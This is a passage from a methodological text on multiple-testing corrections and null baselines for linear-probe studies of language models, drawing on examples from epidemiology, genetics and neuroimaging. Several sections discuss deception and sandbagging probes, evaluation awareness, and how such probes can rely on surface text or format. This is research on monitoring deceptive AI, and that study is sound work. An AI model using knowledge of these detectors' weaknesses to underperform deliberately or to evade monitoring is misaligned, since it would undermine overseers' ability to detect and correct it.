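Researchers can reasonably disagree about some of these groupings. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* notes that the guidelines leave substantial leeway and that the usual recommendation is to define and justify the family in advance. Otherwise, a researcher can choose whichever family keeps the best result significant after correction.

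### The case against correcting across studies

Many researchers would not correct across cards at all. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) credits the clearest objection to Rothman, the first editor of *Epidemiology*. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), Rothman argued that corrections reduce false positives only by missing more real effects. He also argued that routine correction assumes chance is the default explanation for everything observed, whereas empirical research assumes that nature follows regular laws. He thought scientists should be free to pursue leads that may turn out to be wrong.

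Correcting more results together makes real effects harder to detect. In the table, moving from a one-card family to a whole-pipeline family cuts the chance of detecting a moderate effect from 84% to 16%. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replies that the way to avoid missing effects is to use a larger sample. This is often easy in probe studies. With 400 test sentences instead of 100, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.65 would pass even the 240-test threshold about 96% of the time. Rothman's objection is stronger for concepts where labelled examples are scarce.

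Frane also rejects the claim about chance. Two true nulls are enough to nearly double the probability of a false positive, so correcting doesn't require assuming that every null is true. Researchers can still follow up a lead after a correction, because a non-significant result means only that the present evidence can't reject the null.

Another common objection is that the family has no natural limit, so a researcher who has to correct across cards might as well correct across every test in their career. Frane answers that treating each test in isolation is just as extreme, and that most readers care about a particular investigation. The choice of family is "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary", much like the choice of sample size. For probe studies, a shared pipeline is a sensible limit because it makes the next test so easy to run, and the researcher can count its runs.

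*Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (Rubin, 2024) gives a more careful defence of leaving results uncorrected. If a single test at the 5% level decides a claim, such as "this model represents sentiment", the chance of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis for that claim is 5%, even if the researcher makes millions of such claims. A correction is necessary only when a significant result on any one of several tests would establish the claim. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (Rubin, 2026) applies the same argument to tests that the researcher never reports.

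Rubin is right that the other tests don't change this 5%. But someone browsing a hub wants to know how many of the published cards are wrong, and in the 240-test example 36% were. Rubin explicitly leaves false discovery rates out of the argument, and accepts that hiding null results can sometimes bias wider conclusions. The defence therefore gives readers little reason to trust a card that was published because its result was significant.

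Hoffmann and colleagues add that Rubin's rule is easy to exploit. A drug company could test three doses, find that only the third works, and say that it had been making three separate claims all along. A researcher with 240 cards could make the same argument after seeing the results.

Greenland and Hofman (2019) take a middle position in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*. They reject both correcting for nothing and correcting for everything, and say the choice should depend on the purpose of the study and the harm each kind of error would do. They consider Bonferroni suitable only when real effects are very rare and false positives do far more harm than misses. If researchers use a series only to choose which models to study next, a false lead wastes an afternoon, so a lenient correction makes sense. If people might use the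 probe to monitor a model for deception, a false finding could do much more harm.

Greenland and Hofman often prefer hierarchical models, which estimate all the effects together and pull noisy extreme values towards the group average. Such a model could suit 20 scores for the same concept. The researcher still needs to include all 20, because a model fitted only to the successes would pull each score towards an average that is too high.

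### Uncorrected tests on one health survey

Health researchers have published many similar tests separately using data from the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). The survey combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests, and its data are free to download. Software packages can extract the data automatically, so a researcher can swap one health measure or disease for another and run the analysis again.

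For *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched two databases for papers with "NHANES" in the title, together with words such as "association" and "cross-sectional". They kept the 341 that linked a single predictor to a health condition. These averaged four a year from 2014 to 2021, then rose to 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The search was deliberately narrow, so these figures cover only one style of paper, not all research using the survey.

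Depression was the most common condition, with 28 papers. Each reported a significant association between depression and a different predictor, though a few of the predictors were closely related. None of the papers corrected for the tests in the others. Suchak and colleagues pooled the 28 p-values and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which controls the false discovery rate under any form of dependence between tests. Only 13 of the findings remained significant after the correction.

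That number depends on which correction is used and which tests are counted. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and would have removed none of the 28, since every p-value was already below 0.05. But the pool contained only published positive results. If researchers had run 100 tests and the other 72 had failed, Benjamini–Hochberg would also have left 13. Suchak and colleagues did not think the true number of tests could be found, but researchers running a probe series can usually find theirs by keeping logs.

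*More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025), a commentary on the study, points to a similar surge in superficial papers using two-sample Mendelian randomisation, a way of inferring causes from genetic data. Editors and reviewers have linked that surge to easy-to-use analysis pipelines.

Some of the NHANES papers repeat each other. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, counted papers that studied the same exposure and outcome in the same national population, with only minor differences, such as in survey years or age range. They found 411 such papers from January 2021 to July 2025, including the first paper in each set, covering 156 pairs of exposure and outcome. The yearly number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers doubled. They caution that a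 duplicate may be an innocent oversight.

Six papers published within a year linked the same dietary and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease. They are not independent replications, because they all draw on the same survey and any peculiarity of its participants could affect all six. Maupin and colleagues also found three papers reporting that low vitamin D is associated with depression. A more thorough analysis of NHANES data had found that the association disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and access to food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations in total, while the more thorough one had two.

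### Every model, some model, or at least k models

A series often ends in a claim about several models. The correct calculation depends on whether the claim is that a result holds for every model, at least one, or some number in between.

To claim that all 12 models represent a concept, a researcher needs all 12 tests to pass at the 0.05 level but doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons. If even one model lacks the concept, its test has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that all 12 pass is at most 5%. However, this requirement has low power. If each test has an 84% chance of detecting a real effect and the tests are independent, all 12 pass only 12% of the time even when every model has the concept, so one failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks it.

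To claim that at least one model represents the concept, the researcher needs only one of the 12 tests to pass. Any of them could pass by chance, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each test to 0.05/12, or about 0.004.

Claims such as "most models represent this" fall between the two. Researchers can test them with a partial-conjunction test, which checks whether at least k of n effects are real. According to *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021), Benjamini and Heller introduced the method with brain imaging in mind, to find locations active in at least a given number of tasks. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to comparisons of language-processing systems on many datasets.

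The researcher sorts the n p-values, one per model, from smallest to largest and multiplies the k-th smallest by n − k + 1. A result of 0.05 or less supports the claim that at least k models have the concept. The multiplier comes from the hardest case to rule out, in which exactly k − 1 models have the concept. At least one of the k smallest p-values must then come from a model without it, and there are n − k + 1 such models that could produce a small p-value by chance. Setting k = 1 gives the Bonferroni rule for "some model", and k = n gives the uncorrected rule for "every model".

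Here is an example with 12 models, each tested on 100 sentences at a layer fixed in advance:

| k | AUROC | k-th smallest p | Multiplier | Partial-conjunction p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.0002 | 12 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.0008 | 11 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.002 | 10 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.004 | 9 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.646 | 0.006 | 8 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.637 | 0.009 | 7 | 0.063 |
| 7 | 0.626 | 0.015 | 6 | 0.090 |
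| 8 | 0.615 | 0.024 | 5 | 0.120 |
| 9 | 0.603 | 0.038 | 4 | 0.152 |
| 10 | 0.597 | 0.047 | 3 | 0.141 |
| 11 | 0.547 | 0.21 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 12 | 0.506 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.46 |

The data support only the claim that at least five of the 12 models represent the concept, even though ten are significant on their own and a card might well report "10 out of 12". The researcher tests the claim that at least k models represent the concept, starting at k = 1 and stopping at the first p-value above 0.05, here at k = 6. Trying several values of k needs no further correction, because the researcher can overstate the number only if the first false claim in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The Holm procedure identifies the same five models individually.

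"At least five" is only a lower bound, and the true number may well be ten. Dror and colleagues found a similar gap in real results. They compared two sentiment classifiers on 12 combinations of training and test data. One was significantly better in ten, but the partial-conjunction test supported only the claim that it was better in at least six.

The count n has to include every model the researcher tested. If they had tried 20 models and left out eight that failed, the multipliers would start at 20 instead of 12, and the same results would support only a claim about "at least three" models. With the eight failures included, a claim about every model would fail.

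The researcher also has to decide whether direction matters, since some studies score a probe by its distance from 0.5. *Directional replicability* (2025) applies the same formula to the stricter claim that at least k effects have the same sign. The researcher applies the formula once to p-values for scores above 0.5 and once to p-values for scores below 0.5. Doubling the smaller result is a safe way to account for trying both directions.

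### Twelve models and one set of sentences

Because the models in a series usually share their test sentences, errors in their scores tend to go in the same direction. A standard formula shows how much information this costs. Suppose the errors in n scores all have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The average of the scores then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of m independent scores has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

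m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 12 models and a correlation of 0.8, m is 12/9.8, or about 1.2, so the 12 results estimate the average score about as precisely as 1.2 independent results would. Adding more models barely improves the precision, because m can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here. The correlation of 0.8 is only an illustration. A researcher can estimate the correlation for a real series by repeatedly resampling the test sentences and measuring how the models' scores vary together.

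Counting significant results is also misleading when the tests are dependent. If none of the 12 models represents the concept and the tests are independent, three or more will be significant at 0.05 about 2% of the time. With normally distributed errors and a correlation of 0.8, this happens about 8% of the time.

The partial-conjunction formula above remains valid under any dependence between tests, but some more powerful alternatives do not. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 tests of true nulls, two-thirds of them in correlated groups. Fisher's method, which combines p-values as if they were independent, falsely indicated at least one effect in 23.4% of simulations, compared with 4.6% for the Bonferroni version.

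Genetics has the same problem when studies share participants or control groups. In *Multiple Testing of Partial Conjunction Hypotheses for Assessing Replicability Across Dependent Studies*, Dey, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) simulated five studies of 10,000 genetic variants and looked for variants with an effect in at least two studies. Three methods that assume independence exceeded the target false discovery rate of 20% when the correlation was moderate or high. The Bonferroni version stayed within the target, as did a new method that detected up to about 20% more real effects.

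None of these methods can correct for a flaw in the sentences. Rubin points out that a test's error rate covers random sampling error, not systematic error such as badly chosen stimuli. For example, a difference in sentence length between the two classes could make all 12 models pass with tiny p-values. Resampling the sentences won't reveal the problem, because every resample has the same flaw.

A 2026 test of deception probes shows how hard such results are to interpret. A researcher took three datasets that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had used to test deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and ran them through five smaller models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The datasets contained honest and deceptive responses from roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). For each model, the researcher trained a probe on each dataset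 at a fixed relative depth. Each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the dataset used for training, but the average across the 30 tests on a different dataset was 0.468.

When the researcher trained the probes on roleplaying and tested them on sandbagging, the AUROCs were between 0.157 and 0.273 in all five models, so the probes usually ranked honest responses as more deceptive than sandbagging ones. The standard errors were at most 0.016, which puts even the score closest to chance at least 14 standard errors below 0.5. Sampling error can't explain this, and no correction for five tests would change that conclusion.

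The reversal replicates across two model families for these texts, but all five models read the same responses, which a sixth model had written. Readers who saw the results on five separate cards could miss this. The roleplaying responses are free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging responses are multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned something about style or format that happens to have the opposite relationship to deception in the second dataset. Even the smallest model separated honest from deceptive sandbagging almost perfectly when the probe was trained on that dataset, which also suggests a superficial cue. The test can't distinguish this from a real difference in how the models represent the two kinds of deception.

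A useful next step would be to write new roleplaying and sandbagging examples in a common format and run them on the same five models. If the reversal disappeared, the format would be the likely cause. Running a sixth model on the existing texts would add little.

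## Choosing a null that the whole series can share

Corrections for multiple tests start from p-values, and every p-value depends on a null. If the null doesn't account for an explanation such as text format, even a tiny p-value is no evidence against that explanation, and a stricter threshold won't help. The researcher needs a null that fits the claim on the cards. The cards can often share one null because they all come from the same pipeline.

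### The available nulls

| Null | How to build it | What a surviving result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the labels at random, then refit and rescore the probe | Luck, including the probe's ability to fit noise | Anything in the text that goes with the labels |
| Randomly initialised network | Run the same sentences through the same architecture with untrained weights | Word information that survives random processing | Surface features that training makes easier to read |
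| Input embeddings | Average the vectors the model looks up for each token before its first layer | Which words appear in the sentence | Word order and sentence structure |
| Text-only or metadata baseline | Train a classifier on word counts, length, source or similar features | The features in the baseline | Features the researcher left out |
| Random directions | Score the sentences along randomly drawn directions | The possibility that any direction would do | That the fitted direction reads some other property |
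| Rotated activations | Multiply every activation by the same random rotation matrix | Nothing, if the researcher retrains a linear probe | Everything |

The usual starting point is a null made by shuffling labels. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trains its null probes in the same way as its real ones, except that the training labels are shuffled. A real probe succeeds if its accuracy is significantly higher than the null probes' after correcting for multiple tests, and at least 5% higher on average. The second condition matters because the runs reuse the same sentences, so with enough runs even a trivial difference would become significant.

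Each shuffled run has to repeat everything the researcher did with the real labels, including choosing the layer. In simulations, Braun (2026, *Excess Separability*) found that resampling the test items while keeping the fitted probe gave up to 8.7% false positives at a nominal 5%, while shuffling the labels and refitting the probe gave 2.0–2.5%.

The researcher also has to shuffle labels between the right units. If 400 sentences come from 40 templates, and all ten versions of a template have the same label, the researcher should shuffle labels between whole templates so that the ten versions still share one. Shuffling the labels of individual sentences treats the ten versions as independent evidence, which makes the null scores vary too little.

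### The dead salmon and the untrained network

Researchers can also test a pipeline on something that can't have the property in question. Bennett, Baird and colleagues did this for fMRI in a 2009 conference poster, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They showed each photograph for 10 seconds, followed by 12 seconds of rest, and looked for voxels whose signal differed between the two periods.

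Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant at an uncorrected threshold of 0.001, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. Chance would produce about eight on average, and false positives tend to cluster because neighbouring voxels share noise. When Bennett and colleagues controlled the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate, no voxels remained significant, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

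The counterpart for language models is the untrained network in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a version of BERT (an early language model) with random weights. The researchers averaged its activations over each of the 300 film-review sentences, took the principal components of each layer (the directions along which the activations vary most), and correlated each component with the sentiment label. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough for p < 0.05, so a search over many components and layers will find some correlations that large.

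According to the paper, these correlations are the easy case, because a standard correction would remove them. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network. For example, a correction would not necessarily remove the above-chance score of a simple probe on the same activations. An untrained network still gives each word its own vector and passes a scrambled version of it through the layers, so the average activation depends on which words are in the sentence. A probe can use this to predict sentiment, because reviews containing "superb" tend to be positive. With enough sentences, the probe's advantage over guessing would remain significant after any correction, but it would not show what the model had learned.

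The paper's Appendix A gives a test for these cases. The researcher computes a score T for the real model, then runs the same analysis on B randomised versions. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as T) / (B + 1).

Adding 1 counts the real result as one of the possible outcomes, which keeps the false positive rate at or below α for any B. The paper applied this to three tasks, with B = 100:

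- For sentiment, probes on 1,000 sentences beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of trained BERT. None of the layers was significantly better than the randomised networks, though the advantage grew in later layers.
- For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised networks, and the effects were much smaller than when compared with guessing.
- For the locations of named places, the model was Pythia-160m, and the null kept its trained embeddings but randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in coordinates. This fell to about 38% by the last randomised layer, and the trained model's final layers were clearly better than that.

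The sentiment result covers only one small model and activations averaged over whole sentences, so it doesn't show that language models lack a representation of sentiment. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 for sentiment with a method based on activations, compared with 0.83 for a classifier using only words and word pairs. It attributes the gap to negation and sarcasm, which word counts don't capture.

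### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four problems, and a null helps with only some of them:

- Estimation error is variation between seeds, datasets and settings, and includes missing corrections for multiple tests.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the chosen type fits badly, as when no linear probe can read a concept.
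- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim occurs when, for example, a researcher reports that a probe can read a concept as evidence that the model computes it.

Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error, and suitable nulls deal with much of the mismatch. The paper presents non-identifiability as the deepest problem. In its simplest example, two components of a system both copy the input, and either alone is enough to produce the output. Recording more inputs and outputs can't show which component explains the behaviour. A researcher would have to change each component separately and observe the effect.

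Mismatch is probably the most common of the four on probe cards. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* shows how large it can be. Probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts with a peak AUROC above 0.70 in six models. But the correlation between a prompt's probe score and a judge's rating of how far the model verbalised evaluation awareness stayed below 0.19. The probe scores are therefore weak evidence for any claim about what these models write.

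### Comparing the probe with the text

The choice of null can change the apparent size of an effect several times over. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), Bollepally, Yamauchi and West trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to identify which of ten emotions a short description was about. All the scores below come from the same held-out descriptions:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
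| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on input embeddings | 54.5% |
| Classifier on word counts | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The layer 11 probe scores 53 points higher than the shuffled-label baseline, but only nine points higher than the embeddings or the word counts. Nine points on 800 test descriptions is well beyond sampling error, so the layers add something, but most of the accuracy was available from the words alone. The word counts were slightly better than the probe at telling "afraid" from "terrified", at 61.4% against 60.3%.

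The embedding null fails if it uses a token whose embedding is the same in every sentence. In the sentiment study, the probe reads the activation at the full stop. A null probe on the full stop's embedding would score exactly 0.5 even if the words in the sentence predict its sentiment, so the researcher has to average the embeddings of all the tokens instead.

A text-only baseline is the easiest null to share because it doesn't involve the model. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probes several models for the capabilities that a query requires, and uses the same text-only scores for every model. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the Llama 3.1 8B probes got all three labels right 60% of the time, compared with 36–39% for the three text baselines.

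A series that compares each model's margin over a text baseline has to use the same test set throughout, because the margin depends on the test prompts as well as the baseline. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on four models to detect harmful requests. The probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process. On prompts from two other sources, the margin was between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

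*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports this margin as the probe's peak accuracy minus that of the strongest baseline that doesn't use the activations. The margin is useful to put on a card. The researcher should choose the layer on separate data, because the text baseline has no layers to choose from.

### Probes that read surface text or task format

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. The text often reveals the behaviour, for instance through a system prompt that asks for it or reasoning that mentions it. Filtering out those tokens lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to behave in these ways without writing about it. On those models, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered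 evaluations. This training may change how a model represents the behaviour, so the second comparison is less direct, but both results suggest that much of the original signal came from the text.

A probe can score perfectly by detecting the format of the questions. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, probed Qwen3-14B for deductive, inductive and abductive (choosing the best explanation) reasoning, with 250 questions of each type and a different benchmark for each. The probe was 100% accurate at layer 32, and a test with 5,000 label shuffles gave p < 0.0002. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to the benchmarks as well as to the reasoning, so this p-value doesn't show whether the probe detected format or reasoning.

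Sahoo and colleagues then removed everything in the activations that they could predict linearly from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This doesn't establish their conclusion that the separation is entirely due to format. Each benchmark corresponds to exactly one type of reasoning, so removing the benchmark also removes the average difference between reasoning types. Accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if the model represented reasoning perfectly. They acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal. This design can't separate format from reasoning, and the remedy is to find or write questions of all three types in one format.

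Experiments that remove features from activations need their own null. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) removes whatever it can predict from static word embeddings and compares this with two other removals. The first removes a random subspace containing the same share of the variance, to test whether any removal of that size would have the same effect. The second repeats the original removal with the embeddings assigned to the wrong items.

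Subtracting a text baseline can also create false positives. Braun's study tests for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model sees test questions during training. It probes for a difference between suspect questions and similar unseen ones. In simulations without contamination, Braun increased the number of features in the text baseline from 96 to 1,200. The larger baseline was harder to fit with the same number of examples, so its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570. This made the probe look better by comparison, and the false positive rate rose from 3% to 99%. Because a researcher could change the result by changing the baseline's size, its form has to stay fixed for the whole series.

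On real data, Braun first measured how well a classifier could separate the two sets of questions without querying the model. On WikiMIA, a popular dataset for this purpose, the classifier's accuracy was about 0.855 because the two sets came from different periods and covered different topics. Braun's protocol therefore treats any probe result on WikiMIA as inconclusive. On a better-matched dataset, one result had p = 0.0075 after Braun subtracted a baseline estimated from a random split of the unseen questions. Redrawing the split showed that the baseline varied more than the null distribution. Allowing for that variation raised the p-value to 0.0745.

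### Random directions and rotations

Random directions are a weak null for a probe's AUROC. The AUROCs of a direction and its opposite sum to 1, so random directions average 0.5 no matter what the model represents, and only their spread is informative. They are more useful in experiments that change the activations. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) studied 17 concepts in 29 models. Deleting a concept's direction reduced the separation between sentences with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. The damage therefore depends on which direction is deleted.

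The ratio of those two numbers is misleading, though, because it depends on the model's width. In d dimensions, the expected squared overlap between a random direction and a fixed one is 1/d, so doubling the width roughly doubles the ratio. The first version of Henry's paper interpreted a high ratio in Gemma as evidence of more precise encoding, and the second version withdraws that claim. Researchers comparing models of different widths can instead report how many random directions the real direction beats, which doesn't have this problem.

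The 2026 Hugging Face forum thread *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs* shows how a null can be uninformative. The author probed seven small models for categories such as "syntax-like" and "decision-like" processing. Shuffling the labels or replacing the activations with random numbers made accuracy collapse, but rotating the activations preserved almost all of it. The author concluded that the information appears to be in the geometry of the representation rather than in individual neurons.

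A linear probe retrained after a rotation is guaranteed to keep its accuracy. A rotation multiplies every activation h by a matrix Q that preserves lengths and angles. If the original probe has weights w, a probe with weights Qw gives every sentence the same score, because (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h. Qw and w also have the same length, so the usual penalty on large weights is unchanged. Retraining therefore finds an equivalent probe, regardless of the original accuracy or how many neurons carried the information.

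The post doesn't say whether the author retrained the probe. A reply asked about this and reported a small check in which a fixed probe's accuracy could collapse after rotation, while a retrained probe recovered the original accuracy. The post also says permuting the features destroyed most of the signal. But applying the same permutation to all the activations also preserves lengths and angles, so a retrained probe would recover its accuracy then too. The two controls must have differed in some other way, perhaps because the permutation varied between examples.

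Rotation can test a claim about individual neurons. If a probe limited to ten neurons is accurate before rotation but not after, the original neurons matter. For the claims in the thread, the reply recommended predicting the categories from metadata first. In its check on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a label similar to "stabilization" was already easy to predict from the model's confidence in the next token.

### How many null runs are enough

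The formula gives its smallest p-value, 1/(B + 1), when the real score beats every null run. That limits how many tests a researcher can correct for. The last column shows the largest family in which a result could still pass a Bonferroni correction at 0.05.

| Null runs | Smallest p-value | Largest family |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | none |
| 20 | 0.048 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 5 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 50 |
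| 4,799 | 0.00021 | 240 |

Twenty null runs are enough for one test at 0.05, where the minimum is 19. For the series of 240 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/240, or 1/4,800, so each test needs at least 4,799 null runs. With fewer, no result can be significant at this threshold, however strong the effect is.

Henry used ten random directions for each pair of model and concept, so no single pair could reach significance at 0.05. But the real direction beat all ten in all 472 pairs, and chance would produce this in only about 43, so the series as a whole is strong evidence. A small number of runs can also be enough for a clearly negative result. Sahoo and colleagues tested whether adding a direction to the activations improved the model's answers more than adding random ones. Their p-value of 0.286 is what the formula gives if five of 20 random directions do at least as well, since (5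 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

Running 4,799 shuffles for each of 240 tests means refitting probes over a million times. Braun's protocol avoids most of that work by using ridge regression, whose predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. The matrix depends only on the activations, so the computer builds it once and multiplies it by each new set of shuffled labels. With 1,000 items in each class and 2,048 numbers per activation, this took 6.5 seconds to set up and 2.4 seconds for 2,000 shuffles. Refitting the probe for each shuffle would have taken an estimated 1.9 hours. With the matrix method, the null runs for all 240 tests would take under an hour if each test used one layer.

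Randomised networks have no such shortcut, because each one has to process all the sentences. A researcher might instead pool null scores across the series. Twenty runs for each of 240 tests make 4,800 null scores, just enough for the Bonferroni threshold. Pooling is valid only if every test has the same null distribution. Best-layer scores from a 12-layer model, for instance, shouldn't be pooled with those from an 80-layer model, because the best of 80 layers scores higher by chance. The maximum-statistic method, covered in the next section, also needs far fewer runs.

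### What the series gains from sharing

Sharing a null saves work and makes the cards comparable. If one card reports a gain over shuffled labels and the next reports a gain over word counts, readers can't tell which model represents the concept better. With a shared text baseline, the gains differ only because the probes' scores differ.

The researcher can also reuse the same shuffled labels for every model that reads the same sentences. Each shuffle then gives one null score per model, and if a lucky set of sentences raises several models' scores together, the null scores reflect that too. Counting the shuffles in which three or more of 12 models pass shows how often this happens by chance, without assuming that the models are independent.

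Geneticists have shared a null on a much larger scale. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium (2007), in *Genome-wide Association Study of 14,000 Cases of Seven Common Diseases and 3,000 Shared Controls*, compared about 2,000 people with each disease against the same 3,000 controls. Seven separate control groups of that size would have required 21,000 people. The study found 24 associations at its strict threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

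The drawback of sharing controls is that errors in them affect every comparison. If a genetic variant is rare among the controls by chance, it looks more common than it should in all seven diseases. With 2,000 cases per disease and 3,000 controls, the shared controls alone give any two diseases' test statistics a correlation of 2,000/(2,000 + 3,000), or 0.4. The consortium drew half its controls from a birth cohort and half from blood donors, compared the two halves, and found few significant differences. A probe researcher can similarly build the null twice, for example with two sets of random networks or two independently written sets of neutral sentences, and test one against the other.

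### When the shared null is wrong

Henry's paper shows how one mistaken control can mislead a whole series. The first version claimed that a concept's direction settles at a particular layer, and that deleting it there works better than at another layer of similar depth. Rerun on the current data, the original control favored the proposed layers in 361 of 382 pairs (94.5%). But most concepts had several such layers. The experiment deleted the direction at all of them, 2.57 on average, while the control deleted it at only one, matched to the shallowest. With one control layer for each proposed layer, the win rate fell to 263 of 493 (53.3%), which is indistinguishable from chance, and Henry withdrew the claim. Much of the apparent agreement between 29 models came from repeating the same unfair comparison in each one.

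In neuroimaging, the mistake was in the standard software. In *Cluster Failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) analysed scans of 499 healthy people at rest as if they had been performing a task. The task timings were invented, so any difference between randomly chosen groups was a false positive. Across three million group analyses, the three most common software packages should have produced false positives 5% of the time, but with some settings they did so up to 70% of the time.

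The high rates came from tests for clusters of active voxels, which assume a particular mathematical form for how the similarity between voxels declines with distance. Real scans don't follow that form. Tests of single voxels were mostly conservative, and a permutation test, which doesn't make that assumption, gave rates generally close to 5%. All these analyses corrected for multiple comparisons, so the problem was different from the one in the salmon study. The original paper said the results cast doubt on some 40,000 studies, but a published correction changed this to "a number of" studies.

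A wrong null can also produce the same false finding repeatedly. *Overcoming False-positive Gene-category Enrichment in the Analysis of Spatially Resolved Transcriptomic Brain Atlas Data* (Fulcher, Arnatkevičiūtė and Fornito, 2021) describes an example. Many researchers compare a map of some brain property with maps of gene activity, then ask which categories of genes match it best. The standard null compares each category with randomly chosen genes. But genes in the same category tend to be active in the same places, so if one matches by chance, many do. Gene activity and most mapped brain properties also vary smoothly across the brain, which makes chance matches more likely.

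When Fulcher and colleagues tested random brain maps, false positives were on average over 500 times more frequent than they should have been. The gene categories with the highest false positive rates were also the ones that published studies reported most often. A reader would have seen independent teams finding the same categories and taken it for replication. They proposed keeping the real gene data, which preserves the relationships between genes, and replacing the brain map with random ones, including maps that vary as smoothly as the original. Moving labels between whole templates likewise preserves the relationships between sentences.

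### Checking the whole series with genomic control

Geneticists can also check the results themselves for a shared error. Devlin and Roeder (1999), in *Genomic Control for Association Studies*, assume that most genetic variants have no effect on a given disease, so most test statistics should look like chance. The inflation factor λ is the median of the observed chi-squared statistics divided by 0.455, the median expected under the null. If λ is close to 1, the typical result looks like chance. A higher value suggests that something has inflated all the results, such as a difference in ancestry between cases and controls. The usual correction divides every statistic by λ. In the Wellcome Trust study, λ was between 1.03 and 1.11 for the seven diseases.

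For a probe series, the researcher can subtract 0.5 from each AUROC, divide by the null standard deviation and square the result. Suppose none of the concepts is real, but the researcher reports the best of eight independent layers and compares it with the null for a single layer. Then λ would be about 4.2, a clear sign of a problem. Dividing by λ would be a poor remedy, because choosing the best layer shifts the scores upward rather than spreading them out. The researcher should instead repeat the layer choice in every null run.

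Small problems are harder to detect with a few hundred tests than with the several hundred thousand variants in the Wellcome Trust study. With 240 independent tests of true nulls, λ falls anywhere between about 0.7 and 1.3 by chance, and dependence between tests widens the range. Real effects also raise λ. In the 240-test example, the 24 real effects would push it to about 1.26 with no error in the pipeline. The researcher also has to include unpublished results when calculating λ, because it can't be lower than 5.9 if only the significant results are used.

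A cleaner check is to calculate λ where no effect can exist. The researcher assigns random labels to whole templates, as if they were a new concept, and runs the complete pipeline on every model. The researcher then repeats this with many random concepts. If λ is well above 1, the pipeline's p-values are too small, perhaps because its null shuffles individual sentences. The researcher still needs a text baseline to detect a confound such as sentence length in the real concepts, because random labels have no consistent link to length.

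## Correcting a set of results fixed in advance

Once a researcher has defined the family of tests and calculated a p-value for each, the correction takes a few lines of code. The standard procedures differ in how many results remain significant, which error rate they control, and whether that control holds when tests share sentences or layers. They all assume a complete list of tests, so a series that keeps adding models needs different methods.

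### Four procedures on one list

Suppose a researcher probes 12 models for a concept and gets the p-values in the second column. The other columns give each procedure's threshold at the 0.05 level, with a tick where the result remains significant.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
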